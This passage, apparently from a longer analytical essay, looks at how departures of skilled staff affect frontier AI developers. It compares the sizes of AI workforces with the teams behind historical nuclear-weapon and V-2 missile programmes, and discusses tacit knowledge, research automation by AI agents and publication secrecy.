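The implied departure rates are rough, because growth in any one year may be far from the average. If DeepMind's growth has slowed to 10 per cent, for example, its departures are also about 10 per cent a year. Even so, OpenAI seems to have lost researchers and engineers at a high rate for years while remaining one of the leading developers.

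DeepMind's record is harder to interpret. Its Gemini 2.5 models were among the most capable of 2025, but by September 2026 Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

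The departures may have contributed to the slump, but the slump also caused some of them, since people were leaving out of frustration that Google was behind. Gemini 4 doesn't prove that the departures were harmless. Several of DeepMind's most senior people left between June and August 2026, only a few months before the first Gemini 4 model came out, so they may well have worked on it. Google's 2027 models will be a better test of how much their absence matters. Google did, however, build Gemini 4 without the people who left in 2023 and 2024.

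DeepMind has also lost 13 of the 29 people credited on its 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If the departures were evenly spread, the team lost about 11 per cent of its remaining members each year. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released a successor, AlphaFold 3, in 2024, though some of the 13 did not leave until the summer of 2026.

If DeepMind's protein research slows down, the departures may not be the reason. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that the company had moved most of the original authors to other projects, including Gemini, within a year. Reassigning people can also break up a skilled team, although the company can later reunite them.

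### Losses at DeepSeek and OpenAI

The *DeepSeek-V4* report marks ten of its 270 research and engineering contributors as having left, or just under 4 per cent. The true number must be higher, because the list omits at least one person who was an author of all DeepSeek's early papers. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* reports that at least five key researchers had left since the second half of 2025, for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. They had worked on base models, reasoning, text recognition and multimodal systems. But DeepSeek was growing much faster than it was losing people. The Hoover Institution's count of its authors rose by 133 in a year.

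DeepSeek did fall behind for a while. R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but V4 came out late, in April 2026, and was some months behind the frontier. The delay had other likely causes, including the move to Chinese chips and the failed training run that ChinaTalk described. The loss of experienced engineers may have contributed to the failed run, but there is no evidence that it did. Five months later, V4.1-Flash was level with leading closed models on most of DeepSeek's tests, so any harm from the departures was short-lived.

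In 2025, Meta offered very high pay to researchers at OpenAI and other rival companies to staff its new superintelligence lab. OpenAI still gained 5.7 researchers and engineers that year for each one it lost. It released GPT-5 that August, too soon for the losses to have had much effect. More than a year after the recruitment drive, it released GPT-6 Astra. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a statement from OpenAI, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI was describing its own product, but Astra was plainly among the best models available.

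Recruiting from rivals did not give Meta a stable workforce. In 2025, three people joined Meta for each one who left, the lowest ratio among the three companies for which Zeki gave a figure.

An earlier departure from OpenAI had a larger effect on the industry. In 2021 a group of former employees founded Anthropic, and by 2023 it had become a second frontier developer, though OpenAI still had the leading model.

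### What departures cannot test

Departures from AI companies are a poor guide to how much know-how the field has lost, because people who change employers can still do the work, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. The company they left may even regain some of their know-how by hiring from the companies they joined. If they retired instead, no other company would benefit from their departure.

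Departures are also spread over months or years, which gives people time to hand over their work and managers time to find replacements. DeepSeek's ten contributors, for example, didn't all leave on the same day. A company might cope with losing 10 per cent of its staff every year but struggle if the same number left in a week.

Companies also try hardest to keep the people who would be hardest to replace. According to Nolan's 2025 article, OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and at least $20 million in extra equity, to stop them from joining a start-up. If such offers usually work, the people who leave are on average easier to replace than those who stay. Some very senior people have left anyway, so this selection effect is far from perfect.

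Developers were spending more on computing power while losing staff. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) attributes the model's better-than-expected score on an internal index of ability to more computing power and organisational investment. A richer company can run more experiments and recover from more mistakes. Extra money could therefore hide the effect of losing experienced people, and nobody can observe how Gemini 4 would have turned out with the same computing power and the staff who left.

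Together, the cases are good evidence that losing a few well-known researchers does not stop a frontier developer. They are much weaker evidence about whether such losses slow its progress, because a slowdown could easily go unnoticed when a company's budget and staff are both growing.

### How soon a company replaces a tenth of its staff

Suppose that a tenth of a company's research and engineering staff resigns at once, and that the remaining staff then grows at the company's usual rate. If f is the share who leave and g is annual growth, the number of years until headcount returns to its old level is:

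t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(1 + g)

At DeepMind's average growth of 27 per cent, making up the loss of a tenth of the staff would take ln(1/0.9) / ln 1.27 = 0.105 / 0.239 = 0.44 years, or about five months. OpenAI, at its average rate of 97 per cent, would need less than two months, and Anthropic about six weeks. Larger losses take disproportionately longer to make up. A company growing at 27 per cent would need almost three years to replace half its staff.

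The formula holds only if growth continues as before, which is a strong assumption. A company that has just lost a tenth of its researchers may find it harder to attract others, or it may raise pay and recruit faster. Recovery also means only a return to the old headcount, which still leaves a growing company a tenth smaller than it would have been without the departures.

One company can also recruit from its rivals, which the field as a whole cannot do. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23 per cent a year. If total staff grew at that rate, the sector would make up the loss of a tenth of its staff in about six months. But if the lost researchers had left the field, all the replacements would have to be newcomers or people returning from universities and other industries.

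Headcount is a poor measure of skill, because the people who leave may know much more than their replacements. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers who have worked there for an average of two years has 2,000 years of experience in total. If 100 researchers with five years each resign, the company loses a tenth of its staff but a quarter of its experience.

Five months later, headcount is back to 1,000 and total experience has risen from 1,500 to about 1,920 years. The new recruits account for only about 20 of the added years. Nearly all the rest comes from the 900 people who stayed, who have each worked there five months longer. In the short run, the company's recovery depends far more on keeping those people than on hiring replacements.

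But even 1,920 years of experience may leave something out, because one person's experience can't always substitute for another's. If the 100 who left included everyone who had ever rescued a failing training run, their colleagues would not learn to do it by working five more months on something else. They would need to face a failing run themselves, work with someone who had, or find a good record of what to do. Training new recruits also takes up the time of the experienced people who remain.

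### How long the work takes to learn

Job advertisements are one clue to how much experience a newcomer needs. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at American developers required 5.5 years of previous work on average, compared with 1.6 years at Chinese developers. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Chinese companies believe people can learn the work much faster.

Nearly half of that gap comes from counting advertisements that don't mention experience as requiring none. Among advertisements that give a figure, the averages are 5.5 years in the United States and 3.4 in China. More than half of the Chinese advertisements must have been counted as zero for the average to fall from 3.4 to 1.6. Campus recruitment makes up nearly 20 per cent of the Chinese developers' engineering openings, so many of the other zeros are probably advertisements that didn't mention experience.

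Hiring customs partly explain the remaining gap of about two years. The Chinese government presses universities to place graduates through campus recruitment, and ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates. American developers can ask for more experience because they have a larger pool of experienced people to hire nearby.

Neither figure measures how long it takes to learn to train a frontier model. ChatGPT had been public for only about three and a half years when Wu and colleagues collected the advertisements, so few applicants could have had 5.5 years of experience with large language models. Most of the required experience must come from other kinds of software engineering or research. An experienced engineer might learn the specialised part in much less than 5.5 years, but a new graduate may need longer than the Chinese figure suggests.

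New companies provide a more direct test. Anthropic, founded in 2021, released its first Claude model about two years later. By mid-2025 its newest models outscored OpenAI's and Google's on important software engineering tests. xAI, founded in March 2023, released Grok 3, its first model to rival the leaders, in February 2025. DeepSeek started in mid-2023 and released R1 about 18 months later.

These companies therefore took between one and a half and two years to build a competitive model. That includes raising money, hiring staff and obtaining chips, so learning the work may have taken less time. DeepSeek and xAI took no longer than Anthropic, even though they had to match much better models than Anthropic had faced in 2023.

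None of them started with novices, however. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and High-Flyer, an investment firm that already used AI, backed DeepSeek. Another start-up hired about 20 people from OpenAI before its public launch in February 2025 and had a team of about 60 by that June, according to Nolan's 2025 article. The companies' speed is good evidence that a core of experienced people can quickly build a new organisation, but weaker evidence that people new to the work could. These examples also leave out start-ups that tried and failed.

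Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has built its own language model with 560 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues say that building "pretty good" models from scratch is fairly common among Chinese companies outside the AI industry. Meituan presumably hired people with relevant experience, and a pretty good model isn't a frontier model. But the people who can train a large model clearly don't all work at a few specialised developers.

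### Open models and growing secrecy

Newcomers learn faster when others publish their methods and models. DeepSeek released V4 with a technical report and a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. By July 2026, about three months later, an outside team had trained the V4 models further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this training, which ran on Huawei's Ascend chips and adjusted all of the models' parameters rather than a small added part.

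A downloaded model gives a team the result of pre-training but not the ability to repeat it. The developer has already chosen the data and kept thousands of chips working through the main run, so a team can become skilled at post-training without facing those problems. If everyone who can pre-train a frontier model stopped work, other teams could keep adapting the last open model for years, but someone would have to relearn pre-training to build a much better one from scratch.

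Developers have become more secretive. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers on generative AI, the Financial Times reported. By June 2026 frontier companies were generally publishing less of their research, according to The Information. ChinaTalk reported a similar recent trend away from open models in China, although V4's release went against it.

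A six-month delay in publishing slows newcomers down but doesn't stop them. Never publishing a method makes it harder to steal, but does more harm than a delay because a method that only one company knows is lost if that company's staff forget it or leave the field.

Restricting publication to keep know-how inside a company may also encourage researchers to take it elsewhere. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's losses of researchers coincided with its stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules weakened one of the company's main attractions.

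DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that bar some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months after they leave, and it pays them their normal salary during that time. The length of the ban gives some indication of how long a researcher's knowledge remains valuable. A company would have little reason to pay someone not to work for a year if rivals could learn the same things in a month, and a one-year ban would offer little protection if the knowledge stayed valuable for ten years.

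### How much of the research AI systems do

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, are beginning to take over some of the work of researchers and engineers. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

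By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the humans worked more hours in total than the agents. The figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful work they do, so it doesn't mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues. An agent that spends a night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing a serious fault.

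OpenAI reported in November that agents could complete, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model efficiently. In September, OpenAI had found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

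The result for training runs matters because monitoring a run was one of the jobs that engineers learned mainly by experience. If agents can do most of the routine checks, a company needs fewer people on call. But the checks that agents fail may be the ones that need an expert, and the 79 per cent success rate does not measure how serious the failures are.

Google's October report is more cautious about the overall effect. It found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which could mean anything from giving a single sentence of instruction to writing much of the code.

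At the end of November, DeepMind's chief seemed to disagree. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the company's recent progress. According to Faisal, he also said humans would continue to oversee the process.

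Both statements could be true. Progress in AI tends to get harder, so AI systems could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays the same. Agents may also have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements, as Google released three more models. But the October report is the better evidence of how much faster research was going, because it rests on an index that Google had tracked over time, while the November statement rests on an executive's judgement after a successful series of releases.

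### Does automation make researchers easier to replace?

Agents could make a developer less dependent on its staff by preserving what employees know. OpenAI's researchers say agents are especially good at solving problems with the company's internal research software. Fewer people now attend the office hours that several teams set up to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help.

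Newcomers used to get know-how about a company's old code and experiments from experienced colleagues. An AI agent can search the code and experiment logs for answers at any hour, even after the people who wrote them have left. If this works well, a company that loses a tenth of its engineers loses less than a tenth of its ability to do the work, and their replacements learn faster.

AI agents can draw only on what someone has recorded or what they can work out themselves, which limits how much know-how they can preserve. They could also reduce how much people learn from each other. A researcher who asks an agent for a fix may solve the problem without learning why it occurred, and colleagues who would have seen the answer in a shared help channel don't learn from it.

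Automation may instead make the remaining experts more important. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what its agents produce. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Suppose 100 researchers do all the work at a company, and agents then take over 70 per cent of it. If output stays the same, 30 people can do the rest. Losing ten researchers would then remove a third of the company's human capacity, instead of a tenth. The agents couldn't make up the difference, because the ten were doing work that agents could not do.

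However, developers have used agents to do more work while continuing to hire, rather than shrinking in this way. Directing agents is also a common skill. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, at the prices customers pay. Hundreds of people there must be practising how to divide a research problem into tasks, check the results and notice when an agent has gone wrong.

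For now, automation probably makes it easier to replace engineers who write code and monitor experiments, but makes little difference to how hard it is to replace the people who choose what to work on. Few people set the direction of a whole research programme even before AI agents existed. Agents make those decisions more consequential, because each choice now directs more work, but other people may still be able to make them.

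It is uncertain how far AI research will be automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes competing expectations. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming. If it does come, a developer could lose most of its researchers and still make progress, as long as it kept its models and computers.

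Partial automation could cause a problem sooner, by taking over the work beginners learn from. In July 2026, The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. If developers hire fewer interns as a result, they will save money at first, but fewer graduates will get the early experience they need to learn to direct a training run. The loss will not show up in headcounts for several years.

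## How large nuclear and missile design teams were

Departures from AI companies can't show what happens when skilled people leave a technology altogether. Nuclear weapons and missiles are better cases because wars and governments have removed scientists from those fields. These cases are a guide to AI only if the workforces are similar in size, and figures for how many people it takes to make an atomic bomb range from three to 600,000.

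The highest and lowest figures are both defensible because they cover different groups. The total workforce includes everyone a programme employs, including bricklayers and typists. Scientific and technical staff are one part of that workforce. The design team is a still smaller group, made up of the scientists and engineers who work out how the weapon or missile will function.

### The Manhattan Project

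The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, had 125,310 contractor employees at its peak in June 1944. Twenty-two months earlier, it had existed mostly on paper. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) took the peak figure from a once-secret report on the project's personnel.

Far more people worked on the bomb in total, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. The report shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 of these came before the war ended in August 1945, assuming that the project replaced about 17 per cent of its workers each month. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 over five years. These totals may be somewhat high, since anyone who left and came back would count twice.

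Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran the factories that made material for the bombs. At Hanford in Washington state, an average of a fifth of the construction workers left each month because of illness, bad conditions, better jobs or dismissal. The project finished despite this turnover, so it can't have depended on particular builders, even though it needed builders in general.

Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had "a couple thousand people at most", and it barely shows on his chart of the Manhattan Project's workforce. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi say in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the laboratory needed several thousand. The chart covers contractors' employees, so it may omit soldiers who worked there, which could explain some of the difference. A staff of 2,000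 would have been 1.6 per cent of the project's peak workforce.

The number of scientists was smaller still. Norwich University's *Who Were Manhattan Project Scientists* says that several hundred went to Los Alamos, a rough figure that is probably too low for the design team. Much of the laboratory's work turned out to be engineering design, which the physicists had underestimated. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join because the task would be too easy.

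### Later bomb programmes

British planners also underestimated how many staff they would need. In November 1944 they expected a post-war atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the year of Britain's first test, the programme had more than 5,000 "non-industrial" staff, including more than 1,000 on weapons, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a book on the sociology of technology. The term "non-industrial" suggests that the count excludes manual workers and that the total workforce was larger.

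The Soviet project also outgrew its plans. When its chief designer listed 70 people he wanted for the first weapons design centre, he had to explain why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the whole Soviet effort involved about 600,000 people. China's programme involved several hundred thousand, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

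France's nuclear weapons project had more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium. In 1959, shortly before the first French test, it had three times as many.

South Africa built nuclear weapons with far fewer people. In the 1970s, before it had a weapons facility, only three engineers worked on the early theoretical studies and related experiments. In the early 1980s the facility employed about 100 people, of whom 40 worked directly on weapons and only 20 built the devices, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The others worked in administration and security. By 1989, when the government cancelled the programme, the staff had grown to 300, about half of them working on weapons.

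The Wisconsin Project's *South Africa’s Nuclear Autopsy* gives a much higher figure of about a thousand experts for the effort. The two accounts probably don't conflict, because a separate state agency enriched the uranium, which was the hardest part of the job, and its experts would not appear in the weapons facility's headcount.

The Wisconsin Project also quotes the head of that agency as saying that "less than five or ten people" had an overview of the whole programme. South Africa kept the project hidden and gave top secret clearance only to people born there who had no other citizenship. Such rules leave few people with an overview even when many others could understand the work if shown it, so the small number is weak evidence that the programme would have collapsed without those few people.

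The size of these programmes also depended on what they were trying to make. South Africa wanted a few simple weapons and could produce only one or two a year. A country that wanted thousands of compact warheads would have needed more designers and many more production workers.

### Germany's rocket specialists

Counts of the team behind the V-2, the first large liquid-fuel ballistic missile, also vary, because most are counts of the people other countries took after the war. The V-2's developers worked at Peenemünde, a research station on Germany's Baltic coast with thousands of workers. According to *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), they settled their plans for the missile in 1937 and launched it successfully in October 1942, with almost no earlier practical experience. The factory that mass-produced the V-2 used concentration camp prisoners, and perhaps 20,000 people died in its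 camps.

About 120 of the Peenemünde staff went to the United States with their technical director, Wernher von Braun, according to Google Arts & Culture. A December 1946 newspaper headline, which appears in The German Way's *V2 Rocket Development • Peenemünde • Fort Bliss*, gave the number in El Paso, Texas, as 118. These figures show how many specialists the US Army hired, not how many had designed the missile. In May 1945 the head of one of Peenemünde's design sections recommended that the Americans take perhaps 40.

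Petersen argues that earlier histories focused on Peenemünde's leaders and neglected the middle- and lower-level employees on whom the work depended. A count of 120 has the same bias, because it is reasonable for a core design group but leaves out most of the people who made and tested the parts.

The Soviet Union took more people and was less selective. Between 1945 and 1947 it moved around 3,000 German specialists to its laboratories and factories, about 2,300 of them in one operation on the night of 21 to 22 October 1946. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes soldiers waking families early in the morning and telling them to pack for a train to Russia.

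The Soviet group of 3,000 was 25 times the size of von Braun's, but its members worked in aviation, optics and nuclear science as well as rocketry, and only a minority had a university degree. A fair comparison would also count the Germans the United States recruited in those other fields.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that a technology can depend on a few people's unwritten skill. It starts from the common view that the bomb can't be uninvented because everyone knows how it works. That is true of explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy. Much of the physics is in textbooks and would survive anything short of a social catastrophe.

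Tacit knowledge fades without practice and can disappear. If all countries stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last people with the skill would die without having taught anyone. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare anyone who later tried to build a bomb to archaeologists trying to recover the lost art of making stone tools. Reinventing the bomb would still be possible, but it might be about as hard as inventing it was.

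Part of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in computer modelling. The interviews covered only unclassified matters. MacKenzie reports that the interviewees put great weight on "judgment", an experienced designer's feel for what will work and which parts of a computer model to trust. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't. A new designer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

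Few people had that much experience. One interviewee put the number of "good designers" in the United States at about 50 in the late 1980s, down from a maximum of 80 around 1976. Another counted about 70, with 40 at the Livermore laboratory in California and 30 at Los Alamos. The estimates may differ only because the first interviewee was stricter about who was good.

The number of good designers probably fell after the United States stopped designing new warheads. In 2005 the head of the US nuclear weapons agency said that the designers who had taken a weapon from concept to service and still worked at the laboratories "could all be carried in one bus" (Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*). But those designers are a narrower group than good designers, so we can't tell from the two figures how far the number fell.

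A group of this size can shrink almost unnoticed at first. Suppose a country has 60 designers, each with a 30-year career. It needs only two recruits a year to keep the number steady. If it stopped hiring, a third of the designers would be gone after ten years, and their replacements might need another ten years of training.

Workers in the production plants also had unwritten skills, having learned to fill gaps in the specifications. Designers had to decide whether small flaws in finished parts mattered, and in the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Replacing the designers would not have been enough if the plants had also lost their experienced staff.

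### Programmes that had to learn it again

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that started with someone else's knowledge. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from a spy at Los Alamos, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took five years and changed the design. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, tested design, and that Pakistan needed several years to master it.

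These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce material for its bombs. MacKenzie accepts that the delays therefore can't show how long design alone takes. The programmes also had different resources. Britain took two years longer than the United States but had a much smaller workforce, so its inherited knowledge may have saved a lot of effort even though it didn't save time.

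Livermore avoids part of this problem. When the United States founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, it could use the national stock of bomb material, and its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's documents. But it lacked experience. It began with a core of about 40 people, around 20 of them physicists with recent doctorates, and relations with Los Alamos were too strained for easy collaboration. Its first two tests failed in 1953, a third gave disappointing results in 1954, and its first success came in March 1955.

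Even Livermore's case is ambiguous, because the laboratory had chosen to try new ideas instead of copying designs that worked. The more cautious foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test, which MacKenzie acknowledges counts against a strong version of the argument. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs also did so faster than the United States had, which suggests that unwritten skill mattered most at the beginning.

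One weakness of the interviews is that designers had a reason to call their judgement irreplaceable, because the United States was considering a ban on nuclear tests and many of them wanted to keep testing. MacKenzie replies that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the modelling specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were enough. This is a good reply, but he also concedes that almost all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and that simpler weapons allow more error.

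Later writers have put less weight on the designers alone. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs besides physicists, including chemists, electronics specialists, processing plants, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the fading of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system of materials, skills and institutions. On this view, a country that lost only its designers would still have the technology but would have serious trouble training replacements.

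### Three new physicists and the public literature

Livermore had tested the importance of experience long before the sociologists wrote about it. In spring 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The project was called the "Nth Country Experiment", after the question of which country would get the bomb next. A third new physicist joined in March 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966.

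The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records. The physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years. They finished their design in December 1966 and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The laboratory judged the design credible, and one of its experienced designers later told the physicists that a weapon built that way would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

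The summary report drew wide attention when it became public. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes it as an official study that found essentially no secrets left in bomb design.

The experiment is strong evidence that a simple design did not require experienced designers. To keep its own tacit knowledge out, Livermore let the three physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

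However, the three beginners were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had chosen them partly for their ability to do independent research. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the official in charge suggested not. The three also had computer support, a large technical literature published since 1945, and the knowledge, which the Los Alamos staff had lacked, that a bomb was possible.

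A paper design also leaves out most of the work. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and test facilities. The report estimated that producing the material would require plants costing about $60 million and several hundred people to run them. Nobody built the weapon, so it is unknown how many faults would have appeared in production. Britain and the Soviet Union had met most of their difficulties at that stage.

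The experiment therefore conflicts less with the sociologists' evidence than it first seems to. Three able newcomers could design a simple weapon on paper, but building a working one took hundreds or thousands of people with many different skills. The experiment does weaken the idea that a few dozen designers were critical to having any bomb at all, though they may still have been critical to having the most advanced ones.

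Low estimates of how many people it takes to train an AI model need the same caution. Hugging Face's figure of two or three people for a model like Llama 3 assumes they already have the chips, and they would also rely on software and methods that others had developed. Like the Nth Country figure, it covers only the people needed for one part of the work.

### AI in the same three rows

The table compares the AI figures from earlier sections with those for weapons. It lists one AI developer and the whole field separately because a weapons programme had a single employer or a few closely linked ones.

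| | US nuclear weapons | Britain's first bomb | South Africa | V-2 | One AI developer | Several AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total workforce | 125,310 (June 1944) | More than 5,000, probably without manual workers (early 1952) | About 100 (early 1980s), 300 (1989), without uranium enrichment | Thousands | About 5,300 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 10,000 to 12,000 (OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026) |
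| Scientific and technical staff | 2,000 or more (Los Alamos, including support staff) | More than 1,000 (all weapons staff) | About 40 (early 1980s), 150 (1989) | No separate figure | About 450 (DeepSeek, autumn 2026) | 20,900 (ten companies, August 2026) |
| Design team | Several hundred scientists (Los Alamos, wartime); 50 to 80 experienced designers (1976 to late 1980s) | No separate figure | 3 (early studies, 1970s) | About 120 (group taken to the United States) | About 150 (DeepSeek-V3, 2024) | 3,300 to 4,000 language model specialists (rough estimate, 2026) |
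| Source | Wellerstein; Norwich University; MacKenzie | MacKenzie | Institute for Science and International Security | Google Arts & Culture | EconoTimes; DeepSeek's reports | Nolan; Tetley; EconoTimes |

Dividing the AI figures by the weapons figures gives very different answers from row to row.

| Count | AI figure | Weapons figure | AI ÷ weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total workforce | 5,300 (Anthropic) | 125,310 (Manhattan Project) | 0.04 |
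| Total workforce | 5,300 (Anthropic) | 5,000 (Britain) | About 1 |
| Scientific and technical staff | 450 (DeepSeek) | 2,000 (Los Alamos) | About 0.2 |
| Scientific and technical staff | 20,900 (ten companies) | 2,000 (Los Alamos) | About 10 |
| Design team | 150 (DeepSeek-V3) | 50 to 80 (US designers) | 2 to 3 |
| Design team | 3,300 to 4,000 (ten companies) | 50 to 80 (US designers) | 41 to 80 |

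The first row is the least useful because the Manhattan Project built its own factories, while AI developers buy chips and electricity from other companies and rent many of their data centres. For example, Anthropic's 5,300 employees include none of the people who make its chips. This difference also explains why technical staff make up such different shares of the total. Los Alamos had under 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce, while 79 per cent of the people DeepSeek credited on V4.1-Flash worked in research and engineering.

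In the second row, Zeki's ten companies average about 2,090 research and engineering staff each, roughly the number of people Wellerstein estimates worked at Los Alamos. That is twice the number who worked on Britain's first bomb and 14 times the number who worked on South Africa's weapons in 1989. The AI field therefore resembles ten Los Alamos laboratories more than one, although many of those 20,900 people don't work on frontier models.

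The third row is the most relevant to critical expertise but also the least reliable, because the American designers had five to ten years of specialised training, while the AI specialists include people who started last year. Earlier sections treated it as plausible, but did not establish, that only 300 people had led the pre-training of a frontier model from start to finish. If that figure is right, counting only those people would reduce the ratio of AI specialists to American designers from between 41 and 80 to about four to six.

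The designer counts also cover only the United States, whereas the AI figures cover companies in several countries. Four other countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the 1970s. If those countries together had twice as many designers as the United States, which is only a guess, all these ratios would fall by two-thirds. The AI field would then have between about one and 27 times as many comparable experts as the nuclear powers had. The range is wide mostly because it depends on who counts as an expert, so the comparison can't show by itself that AI is safe from a loss of know-how.

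### Why the numbers mean different things

Even if the two workforces were the same size, the AI workforce would be easier to rebuild. Weapons designers work for a government, and those who leave the programme cannot lawfully practise the skill elsewhere. When South Africa ended its programme, it converted its weapons facilities to commercial work. If an AI company closed, its staff could move to several competitors, all of which want people with their experience.

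New AI specialists also have more ways to learn than bomb designers did. Bomb designers needed security clearance and years of apprenticeship at one of a few laboratories, and US law made any new weapons design secret from the moment someone thought of it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where countries with new nuclear programmes found their workers, if not among unemployed Soviet scientists. AI specialists, by contrast, can learn at universities and ordinary software companies, by training small models themselves, and by reading the reports that some developers publish.

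AI researchers can also find out much faster than weapons designers whether their judgement is good. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and each explosion destroyed the instruments closest to it. Designers often got a single overall result that several theories could explain. An AI team can run hundreds of small experiments, as the Tülu 3 team did, measure each one in detail and repeat any that look odd.

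Another large difference is that a trained AI model can be copied exactly. Two weapons built to the same design are never quite the same, because materials and suppliers change and, as one of MacKenzie's sources put it, documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication". Even if every employee of an AI model's developer vanished, anyone with the model's file and enough chips could still run it.

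The training software is just as easy to copy. A successor team would still have to relearn unwritten know-how, but it would start with working programs, whereas Britain started with a manual written from memory.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's scenario also requires the whole world to stop designing nuclear weapons for about two generations. A gap that long is hard to imagine in AI without a lasting international ban, because any company or country that continued would preserve the skill and could teach it to others.

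### Where AI is more like a weapons programme

Nuclear weapons work and frontier AI research are most alike in their need for scarce equipment. A physicist without bomb material could design a weapon but not build one, just as an engineer without thousands of chips can study large training runs but not carry one out. This scarcity limits how many people can practise as well as how many can succeed. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. If the cost of a frontier training run keeps rising faster than most budgets, people at universities and smaller companies will fall further behind in the skills they could learn only by working on the largest runs.

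Buying equipment doesn't remove the need for those skills. In the years before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought much of what it wanted for its nuclear programme, but its staff still needed time to learn to use it, and they had not produced enough material for one bomb when the war ended the effort. A company that bought 10,000 chips would also need people who had kept a cluster of that size running, or time to train them, though unlike Iraq it could hire openly.

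Bomb designers also had to judge where their computer models would be wrong, and AI researchers have to do the same with predictions from small test models. Microsoft AI's ladder turns part of that judgement into a formula, but somebody still has to choose what to test and decide whether the fitted curve is believable. Only someone who has compared many such predictions with finished models is likely to be good at this, and each full-sized run adds only one comparison.

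Secrecy could make AI development more like weapons work. There were few bomb designers partly because governments wanted few people to know how to design bombs. If AI developers keep publishing less and divide sensitive work among separate teams, fewer people will understand a whole training run, even if the number of researchers keeps growing.

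## What followed when scientists were killed, dismissed or taken away

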